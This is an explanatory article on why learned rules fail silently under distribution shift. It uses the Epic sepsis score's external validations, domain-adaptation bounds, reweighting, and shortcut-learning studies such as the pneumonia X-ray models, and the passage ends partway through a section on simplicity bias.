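# When learned heuristics transfer to new domains, and how declared limits can prevent silent misapplication

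## What does it mean for a learned rule to transfer, or to fail silently?

A learned heuristic is a rule for judging or acting that a person or machine has acquired from examples or experience rather than derived from first principles. An experienced nurse's sense of which patients are about to get worse is one. A neural network that sorts photographs contains many, and some AI agents write their own in the notes they keep on past tasks. People apply these rules in new settings, such as another hospital or a later year. Sometimes a rule works there, but when it fails, it still returns an answer that looks like any other, so the failure can go unnoticed for years. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and medical researchers study this problem under names such as domain adaptation, transfer learning and external validation.

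### The Epic sepsis score

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory reaction to an infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, supplies hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score about every 15 minutes. The first version, from 2018, was a penalised logistic regression, in effect a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record. Epic fitted the weights on data from three health care organisations. Hundreds of US hospitals then started using the model.

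In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the score on their own hospital's patients, covering 27,697 people over 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the score flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), an alert meant sepsis only 12% of the time, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

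Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis in the training data. Epic counted cases as sepsis if hospitals had billed them as sepsis, and billing habits differ from place to place. It also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way predicts whether and when clinicians will recognise sepsis. Singh did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis differently. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* quotes Epic's correspondence with Pew, in which the company similarly objected that the researchers had used another definition and had not calibrated the model to their local patients.

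None of this triggered an error message at the hospitals. The software processed each record, computed the sum and returned a number in the usual range, as it had for the patients in Epic's training data. The scores may even have looked good. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, analysed 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations and varied which scores they counted. With every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87, and 79% of septic patients had crossed the alert threshold. With only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUROC was 0.62. With only those from before clinicians had begun tests or treatment, it was 0.47, and the share of septic patients over the threshold fell to 20%. A doctor checking the scores late in a stay would therefore have seen high ones for most septic patients, many of whom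 were already on antibiotics.

MedCity News (2021) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had never reviewed many of the prediction models used in hospitals, which left each hospital to find out whether a tool worked on its own patients.

Later tests of the first version mostly agree with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC across nine hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the review mostly covered first-generation models, and that it already advises customers to validate and customise locally.

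The company had by then replaced the model. Version 2, from 2022, uses decision trees that each hospital can tune on its own past patients, and it predicts Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Despite this large improvement, a hospital still cannot adopt the score unexamined, because the same threshold performs differently at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, needed 37. Michigan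 would have caught fewer cases at Emory's threshold. All four systems had tuned the model first, so the study does not show how version 2 performs without tuning. As of August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still running version 1.

### Domains, transfer and limits

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, define a domain as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and a probability distribution over them. Less formally, it is a setting with its own mix of cases and its own relation between what one can observe and what is true. A rule is learned from examples in the source domain and used in the target domain. For the first sepsis score, the source was Epic's three organisations and the target was Michigan, or any other hospital that installed it. Cases from outside the source domain are called out-of-distribution.

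Transfer happens when something learned in the source domain helps in the target domain. In negative transfer, it makes the results worse than they would have been without it, so identifying negative transfer requires a baseline. An AUROC of 0.63 falls well short of what Epic reported, but it is better than ranking patients at random, which would give 0.5. Kamran and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.47 for scores from before treatment, so a hospital that prioritized patients by those scores alone would have done slightly worse than by choosing at random.

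A silent failure is a wrong output that comes with no error, warning or drop in stated confidence. The remedy discussed in later sections is the scope condition, a fact that must hold for a rule to apply. Epic's reply to the Michigan study contains two scope conditions. The hospital must have calibrated the model to its own patients, and it must define sepsis the way Epic does. A scope condition becomes a declared limit when someone writes it down and passes it on with the rule.

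Version 2 of Epic's sepsis score is unreliable in the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, so Epic recommends discarding those scores, and Wong and colleagues did so. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, met the sepsis criteria within that first hour and so had no usable score beforehand. This limit stops staff from trusting a bad score, but those patients still have to be found by other means.

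### Three kinds of shift

Any difference between the source and the target domain is a distribution shift. Write *x* for the inputs (the patient's record) and *y* for the right answer (sepsis or no sepsis). The probability of meeting a given pair splits up in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Kouw and Loog use these pieces to separate three simple cases, each of which changes one piece and holds its partner fixed.

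**The inputs shift.** In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Kouw and Loog give the example of a pollster who asks people on a city's main square whether the city is overcrowded. People from the centre say yes and people from the outskirts say no, wherever they are asked, but the square has too many people from the centre. A hospital with an unusual number of cancer patients can pose the same problem for a sepsis model. The nine-hospital study found worse performance where cancer, multiple illnesses and sepsis itself were more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, though that pattern probably mixes several kinds of shift.

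**The answers become more or less common.** In prior shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) does not. For example, there are more or fewer ill patients, but they look the same as before. This can still cause harm. Suppose two hospitals each run the same test on 1,000 patients. The test has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the ill) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of the healthy).

| | 20% of patients are ill | 2% of patients are ill |
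|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 16% |

The test, its sensitivity and its specificity are the same in both columns, and nothing raises an error. But a doctor who learned at the first hospital that an alarm usually means illness will be wrong about five alarms in six after moving to the second.

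The effect also occurs in real hospitals. At the 60% sensitivity setting, version 2 of the sepsis score had a specificity of 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 88% at Oregon Health & Science University, so it was clearly better at detecting sepsis in Cleveland. Yet 20% of the Cleveland alarms were right, against 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients in the Oregon analysis (6.4% against 1.8%).

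**The relation between inputs and answers shifts.** In concept shift, p(x) stays the same but p(y | x) changes, so the same record now calls for a different answer. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) come close to isolating this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran version 2 of a sepsis prediction model in the background on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and evaluated the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, 0.94 under SEP-1, the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition.

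The rise is a little surprising, and it did not make the alarms more trustworthy. At cut-offs that balance missed cases against false alarms, 11.4% of alarms were right under Sepsis-3 and 6.8% under SEP-1. This is partly because SEP-1 counts far fewer patients as septic (1.2% against 2.9%), so changing the definition also caused a prior shift.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) extends this third category, under the name semantic shift, to answers that did not exist in training. An example is a fox shown to a classifier whose only labels are "dog" and "cat".

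The three differ in how easily they can be detected. A hospital can spot a shift in its inputs by comparing its records with the source records, without knowing any diagnoses. A pure concept shift doesn't change the records, so this comparison can't reveal it. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled cases from the target domain, meaning cases for which someone has established the right answer. The Michigan team had to supply such cases.

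### Calibration

Many rules give a probability along with an answer, and one might hope that it would drop when the rule is out of its depth. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct: of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

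ECE = Σ (n_g / N) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. It gives 30 with 80% confidence and gets 21 right, or 70%, a gap of 10 points. It gives the last 20 with 95% confidence and gets 15 right, or 75%, a gap of 20 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.07. That seems small because the average hides the 20-point gap on the answers the model is most confident in.

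The alarm example shows that a small average error can include a large error for some patients. For a yes-or-no risk, expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the predicted risk and the share of patients who turn out to be ill. At the first hospital, the correct risk is 69% after an alarm and 2.7% after no alarm, so predictions using those numbers have an ECE of zero. If the second hospital keeps the same numbers, it overstates the risk after every alarm by about 54 percentage points. But alarms make up under 12% of the results there, so the ECE is only about 0.08.

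Dutta and colleagues report expected calibration errors of 0.05 for Sepsis-3, 0.06 for the surveillance definition and 0.07 for SEP-1. These average errors of five to seven percentage points are large, because only 1.2% to 2.9% of patients had sepsis.

### Pretraining and the edge of the source domain

Much of current machine learning tries to avoid these problems by training on a very broad source domain. In transfer learning as Tamang and colleagues describe it, developers first train a model where data are plentiful (pretraining) and then adjust it with a smaller set of labelled examples from the task at hand (fine-tuning), which saves them from labelling a whole new training set. Large language models follow this pattern, starting from an enormous body of text. Breadth helps because an input unlike anything in a narrow training set may resemble thousands of examples in the pretraining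 data. But the data still end at some date and omit whatever nobody recorded or shared, and their mix of common and rare cases may differ from the mix at a particular hospital. Concept shift sets a harder limit. When the same input has different correct answers in two domains, no rule that uses only the input can be right in both, however large its training set. Some patients at Mass General Brigham had sepsis under one definition and not under another, so a model cannot give the right answer for them until someone specifies which definition applies.

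## What must be true for a rule learned in one domain to work in another?

When source and target are the same domain, learning theory offers a fairly strong guarantee. Suppose a learning method tries 1,000 candidate rules on 10,000 labelled cases from one hospital and keeps the best one. A standard result quoted by Kouw and Loog gives at least a 95% chance that the rule's true error exceeds its error on those cases by no more than √((log 1,000 + log 40) / 20,000) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The proof assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. If they come from another hospital, the labelled cases guarantee nothing by themselves, however many there are, so some further fact has to connect the two domains.

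### A ceiling on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result about what that fact might be. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the mail of existing users and then given to a new user, who receives different mail but largely agrees with the others about what spam is. For yes-or-no questions, and for any rule *h* that the learning method could have chosen, they showed that

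ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ

The left side is the target error, the share of target cases that the rule gets wrong. The first term on the right is the source error, which anyone with labelled source cases can measure.

The divergence *d* measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways this class of rules can detect. If two spam filters disagree on 4% of the old users' mail and 14% of the new user's, the gap is 10 percentage points. Half the divergence is the largest such gap over all pairs of available rules. Counting disagreements requires no labels, because it doesn't matter which filter is right. In practice, one estimates *d* by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If the best available classifier gets 45% of each group wrong, half the divergence is 1 − (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.10. If it separates them perfectly, half the divergence is 1 and the bound is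 useless.

The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error (source error plus target error) that any single rule can achieve. If the new user counts newsletters as spam and the old users don't, no single filter can classify newsletters correctly for all of them, so λ is large.

The proof takes three steps. Call the best joint rule *h\**.

1. Whenever *h* is wrong about a target case, either *h\** is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So the target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h\** plus the rate at which the two disagree in the target domain.
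2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most ½ d higher than the rate at which they disagree in the source domain.
3. Whenever they disagree on a source case, at least one of them is wrong. So they disagree there at a rate no higher than their two source errors added together.

Adding these up leaves the source error of *h*, half the divergence, and both errors of *h\**, which together are λ.

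If the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.10 and λ is 0.02, the target error is at most 0.17. If λ is 0.40 instead, the bound rises to 0.55, higher than the error expected from tossing a coin, so it guarantees almost nothing. A λ of 0.40 means that no rule's source and target errors sum to less than 0.40, so a rule with a source error of 0.05 must have a target error of at least 0.35.

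Even a small λ can matter when the condition is rare. In the Mass General Brigham sepsis study, the inputs were identical under every definition of sepsis, so the divergence was zero. But the broadest definition counted 2.9% of patients as septic and the narrowest 1.2%, so the two disagree about at least 1.7% of patients. Any single rule is wrong about each of those patients under one of the two definitions, so λ is at least 0.017. By comparison, a rule that never raises an alarm has an error of only 0.029 under the broadest definition and 0.012 under the narrowest. A bound on overall error is therefore not much help to a doctor judging whether an alarm is right.

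### Why unlabelled cases are not enough

A hospital can estimate the first two terms without diagnosing anyone. It can't estimate λ this way, because λ includes the target error of *h\**, and measuring that error requires correct diagnoses. Most later bounds have the same problem. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 groups of bounds and marks 16 as containing a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

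*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that methods that see labelled source cases but only unlabelled target cases cannot do without λ. The paper examines three assumptions: the relation between inputs and answers stays fixed (covariate shift), the divergence is small, and λ is small. Even when covariate shift holds, every such method fails on some target domains if either of the other two assumptions is dropped.

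Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a short proof for the case where the source and target inputs differ too much. Suppose 30% of the target patients are children and the source has none. Two possible target hospitals have the same right answer for every adult and opposite right answers for every child. The source data and the unlabelled target records are the same in both cases, so any method returns the same rule. Whenever that rule is right about a child in one hospital, it is wrong about that child in the other. As a share of all patients, its errors on children add up to 30% across the two hospitals, so in at least one of them it gets at least 15% of patients wrong.

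Even when the divergence is small, the assumption of a fixed relation doesn't guarantee a small λ, as an artificial example shows. Age is the only input, and the only rules are age cut-offs. The source patients are spread evenly over the even ages from 20 to 78 and are all healthy. The target patients are spread evenly over the odd ages from 21 to 79. Any cut-off divides the two groups almost identically, so half the divergence is at most about 0.03. No age occurs in both domains, so the assumption of a fixed relation holds trivially. Yet the target patients could all be healthy, which makes λ zero, or all be ill, which makes it nearly one, and the unlabelled data can't show which is the case.

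Even when stronger assumptions make learning possible, it can require a very large number of cases. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found settings where the total number of cases needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when a simple rule answers every target case correctly. Most of those cases can be unlabelled target cases, however, which are usually easy to collect.

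Domain-adversarial training, a popular engineering approach, is also affected because λ can't be observed. A network learns to recode its inputs so that a second network cannot distinguish source from target, which lowers the divergence. But the recoding may discard information that the answer depends on, which Zhao points out raises λ, and engineers see only the fall in divergence. Kouw and Loog (2019) review the whole family of such methods in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* and conclude that every one fails in some setting, because each relies on a condition that its users have to assume.

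### Reweighting when the inputs overlap

In the 1970s, economists estimated what women could earn from the salaries of women who had jobs. Those women differed from the rest in age, education and number of children, and the estimates did not hold for women in general. If the trouble is only that the source has the wrong mix of cases, one can correct it by counting some cases more heavily than others. The weight of a case is

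w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

that is, how common such cases are in the target divided by how common they are in the source. Unlabelled records are enough to estimate both. The correction works under two conditions. Every kind of case in the target must also occur in the source, since otherwise the formula divides by zero. And a given input must have the same right answer in both domains, which Mohri, in lecture slides on domain adaptation, also makes a condition for correcting a biased sample.

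Suppose 80% of source patients and 30% of target patients are under 65, and a developer has to choose between two rules.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on patients under 65 | 5% | 10% |
| Error on patients 65 and over | 30% | 15% |
| Overall error in the source | 10% | 11% |
| Overall error in the target | 22.5% | 13.5% |

Under ordinary training, the developer would pick rule A. To reweight, the developer counts each younger patient as 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 of a case and each older one as 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 cases. Among 1,000 source patients, rule A makes 40 mistakes on the younger group and 60 on the older. That gives 40 × 0.375 + 60 × 3.5 = 225 weighted mistakes per 1,000 patients, or the 22.5% in the table. The same calculation for rule B gives 13.5%, so the developer picks B without using any diagnoses from the target population.

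Reweighting becomes unreliable when the source has few cases like those in the target. If only 10 of the 1,000 source patients were 65 or over, each would count as 70 cases, and one more mistake among them would raise the estimated target error by seven percentage points. If the source had no older patients, reweighting could not account for them at all.

Reweighting can also do harm. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the data available for training, but reweighting clearly helps in one and does severe damage in the other. The table can illustrate this if the relation between inputs and answers shifts as well. Suppose older patients at the target hospital differ in some unrecorded way, so that rule A misjudges 10% of them and rule B misjudges 40%. Rule A would then have a target error of 8.5% and rule B one of 31%. The developer would have the same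 records and weights, and so would still choose rule B.

### Rules that use only a few features

Requiring overlap on every input is so strict that it rules out changes nobody would expect to cause trouble. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a classifier of cats and dogs whose training photos all happen to have a red pixel in the top-left corner, while in the new photos that pixel is yellow. A classifier can separate the old photos from the new ones perfectly by checking that pixel, so half the divergence is 1 and the 2010 bound guarantees nothing useful. Reweighting also fails, because no old photo matches a new one in that corner.

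Their way out is to assume that the right answer depends on at most *k* of the *n* recorded features, and to consider only rules that also use at most *k*. The number of training cases must satisfy

m ≥ C · (V + k log n) / ε · log(1 / (δε))

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such rule that fits all the training cases has an error of at most ε in any target domain where the relevant features have the same joint distribution as in the source. The other features may change arbitrarily. *V* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of rules on *k* features, which measures their flexibility as the largest number of cases they can label in every possible way. *C* is an unspecified constant, so the formula shows how the requirement grows but not the actual number of cases. The term k log n accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is small. For k = 5, going from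 a thousand features to a million raises it from 35 to 69.

The relevant features include both those the learned rule uses and those that determine the right answer. Suppose the right answer is always the value of feature 1, and feature 2 was always 0 in training. A rule that gives the value of feature 1 when feature 2 is 0, and the opposite value when feature 2 is 1, fits the training data perfectly. If feature 2 is always 1 in the target domain, this rule is wrong every time. A user can list the features in a learned rule and compare them across domains. Listing the features that determine the right answer is harder, and again requires either labels or knowledge of the subject.

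The result also depends on what counts as a feature. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1946 with the word "grue", which Aaronson and colleagues define as green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald so far has been both green and grue. Predicting green takes one feature, the kind of stone, whereas predicting grue also takes the date, so a preference for few features favours green. But people who had grown up with "grue" as a basic word would need the date to predict green instead. The paper partly answers this with a second theorem, which covers rules that depend on a few combinations of features, however the features are chosen. This theorem needs more data, because the amount required grows in proportion to *n* instead of its logarithm.

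Two of the theorem's conditions can be relaxed. First, the relevant features need not match exactly, as long as anything reasonably common in the target is at least *r* times as common in the source. The required number of cases then grows by a factor of roughly 1/r. Second, the answers need not follow any rule perfectly. If they don't, the target error is at most (opt + λ) / r + ε, where opt is the lowest source error of any available rule. The bound therefore depends on λ again, and imperfect overlap multiplies its effect. With opt at 0.01 and λ at 0.02, the bound is 0.03 + ε for a perfect match and 0.30 + ε for an *r* of 0.1.

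To see whether sparse rules transfer better in practice, Aaronson and colleagues trained models on 2024 census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and tested them on 58,797 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, and they varied how strongly training penalised using more of them. With about 100 columns, accuracy (averaged over the two classes) was 87.5% on Californians held back from training and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700, it was 87.6% in California and 77.3% in Texas. A developer with only Californian data would have seen no reason to avoid the larger model. Very small models did worse in both states, and finding the best number of columns for Texas required Texan labels. The experiment shows an association but doesn't test the theorem, because it compared features across the two states one at a time and nobody knows which features truly determine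 income.

### Learning from many domains

Another option is to collect data from several hospitals and keep a rule that works in all of them. A fixed rule that fails in 30% of hospitals still has a 34% chance (0.7³) of working in three hospitals picked at random, and a 3% chance of working in ten. Epic trained its first sepsis model on data from three organisations. A learning method is more likely to keep a rule that fails elsewhere, because it searches through many rules and may find one that happens to suit the hospitals in its data.

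*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) works out how much worse. Its only assumptions about how the domains are related are that they are random draws from some larger family and that at least one available rule does reasonably well in all of them. Other theories assume, for instance, that the causes of the outcome work the same way everywhere.

Their central quantity is the domain shattering dimension, *G*. Fix an acceptable error, say 30%, and a margin, say 5 points. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some available rule has an error below 25% throughout the first group and above 30% throughout the second. *G* is the size of the largest such set. While rules can succeed and fail in any combination, success in the domains already seen is no evidence about the rest. After training on *n* domains, the share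 of domains in which the learned rule exceeds the acceptable error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most on the order of

(G · log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general, though the bound holds for a slightly larger family of domains and a somewhat stricter error limit. Halving the share of failures therefore takes a little more than twice as many domains, such as hospitals, and adding patients from the same hospitals would not achieve it.

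The method behind this result minimises the error in the worst domain seen. Training on pooled data instead can favour a rule that fails in some domains. Suppose one rule has an error of 30% everywhere, and another has an error of zero in half the domains and 50% in the other half. Pooled training picks the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25%, even though in half the domains it is no better than guessing between two answers.

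*G* is never more than a constant times V · log(1/margin), so if a class of rules is simple enough to learn in one domain, a finite number of domains also suffices. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that *G* is generally hard to compute, so it is difficult to say whether a given project needs ten hospitals or a thousand. Their theorem also makes the strong assumption that domains are drawn at random. They took up the problem because medical research at leading institutions often fails to carry over to remote communities, but if a developer samples only from large teaching hospitals, the theorem covers other large teaching hospitals and not rural clinics.

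### The assumption as part of the result

For large neural networks, none of these formulas gives a usable number. The full version of the 2010 bound has one more term, for estimating the divergence from *m* unlabelled cases per domain:

4 · √((2V · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

Linear rules on nine measurements have a VC dimension of 10. With 10,000 cases from each domain and 95% confidence, the bound's sample-size term alone is 0.57. Linear rules on the pixels of a one-megapixel greyscale image have a VC dimension of about a million, and the term drops below 0.5 only after about 2.9 billion images per domain. Large networks are even more flexible. The divergence also loosens the bound, because it is a worst case over all pairs of rules, including pairs that no training run would produce. The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a tighter version that fixes the learned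 rule and searches only over the other rule in the pair. Networks often transfer far better than any of these bounds can guarantee, so a useless bound is not evidence that a model will fail.

Labelling cases from the target domain is the most direct alternative to assuming how it relates to the source. For a single rule chosen beforehand, 500 randomly selected and correctly labelled target cases are enough to estimate its error rate to within about six percentage points, with 95% confidence, whatever the source looked like. If there are too few labels to train on alone, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues show how to combine them with plentiful source data. If the combined error gives weight α to the target error and 1 − α to the source error, it differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ), so the relation between the domains matters less as α rises.

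Even using the 500 labels requires assuming that future patients resemble the ones in the sample. Every guarantee of transfer depends on some such assumption about how the domains are related, and without it the promised error rate is false for some target domain. The assumption is therefore part of the result, because a hospital that receives only the rule and its error rate can't tell whether that rate applies to its own patients.

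## Why do models learn rules that hold only where they were trained?

Developers usually test a model on held-out cases, which come from the source domain but weren't used in training. This test exposes a model that has only memorised its examples, but it can't distinguish between two rules that agree throughout the source domain and disagree elsewhere. Both rules are also equally accurate on the training data, so something other than accuracy determines which one the model learns.

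*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The stars were also bigger, so shape, position and the number of white pixels all gave the right answer. Nothing in the pictures marked shape as the intended cue. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once position no longer matched the label, which showed that it had learned position. A cue like this is called a shortcut because it predicts the right answer in the source domain but has no stable link to it elsewhere. A convolutional network, whose design makes position hard to use, would not have learned this rule from the same pictures.

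Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in one experiment told maze walls apart by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be using its colour, which was odd because rats see colour poorly.

### Many rules with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many rules that do equally well on held-out cases from the source domain (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). One of their examples is a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A forecaster can estimate only this difference from early case counts. The rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. The two forecasts agree for weeks, but the first peaks with 30% of the population infected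 at once and the second at under 5%. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help a forecaster choose between them, but more early case counts would not.

Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers, so they leave far more room for this. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs had no detectable relationship to its accuracy on pixelated ones. In another test, two copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but markedly different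 calibration on a fifth.

In such cases, a rule that transfers better may be just as accurate on the source domain as the shortcut, and luck determines whether the developer gets it. In other cases, the shortcut improves source accuracy, so a developer who picks the most accurate model picks the shortcut.

### The X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The best-known medical example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, and used X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network as an outside test. A network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from the two combined, but 0.82 on the Indiana images.

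The combined AUROC of 0.93 was itself misleading. The same network reached 0.81 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.73 on the NIH's alone. The combined figure is higher than both because 34% of Mount Sinai's images were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without examining the images, gives an AUROC of 0.86.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system from the image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the system. To test whether the pneumonia networks used such clues, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources.

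| Pneumonia rate in training data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks scored on images from the hospitals where they were trained, but their scores at Indiana did not improve. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the decline in the last column could be due to chance, but the gap between the two columns is too large for chance to explain.

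Learning from several hospitals is one way to find rules that transfer, but with only two hospitals whose disease rates differ this much, it also creates a shortcut. Pooling did not clearly make the original network worse in Indiana, where networks trained on one source alone scored 0.73 and 0.76. The danger was that a hospital there would have expected 0.93. Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem, because a network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient ones every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

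### Why easy cues win

When several cues would work, models tend to learn the easiest one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined pairs of images. A handwritten 0 always came with a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to sort the pairs perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the digits, and swapping the photographs had no effect. Neither using larger networks nor applying several standard remedies changed this. Models can also learn an easy cue when a harder one is more accurate. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports networks that learned from a few coarse patterns in images although the many fine ones predicted the answer better.

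Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain part of this with a simplified mathematical model of training. One of their test cases is a set of bird photographs in which 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. In the model, the error that a network can still remove by using a given feature shrinks over time *t* as

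e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate and λ is larger for features that mark out large groups of examples. If λ is ten times as large for the background as for the bird's own appearance, then by the time the network has removed 10% of the error tied to the bird, it has removed 65% of the error tied to the background.

Longer training does not even this out. In the simplest case, the weight that a fully trained linear network gives to the feature marking a group is

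w = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the examples, *m* is how far its centre lies from zero, and *v* is the average variance within groups. With *m* and *v* both 1, a group with 95% of the examples gets a weight of 0.49 and a group with 5% gets 0.05. If *v* were almost zero, both would get nearly 1. So the shortcut keeps its hold because real examples vary. The proofs cover only linear networks, but Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in larger ones.

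Whether more data helps is less obvious. Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset grows, since the extra photographs of cows also show grass. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more precise account. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training answers, whose expected length is, apart from a constant for each case,

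L + N · D

Here *L* is the number of bits needed to write down the rule, *N* is the number of cases, and *D* is the number of extra bits per case needed to correct the rule's predictions. Their test task is to say whether a handwritten digit is below or above 5. The digit's colour is an easy but unreliable cue. Watermarks, which are hard to learn, reveal which source an image came from. With invented numbers, the totals might look like this:

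| Rule | L | D | 1,000 cases | 20,000 cases | 200,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.20 | **300** | 4,100 | 40,100 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | **2,000** | 11,000 |
| Shape and watermarks | 5,000 | 0.01 | 5,010 | 5,200 | **7,000** |

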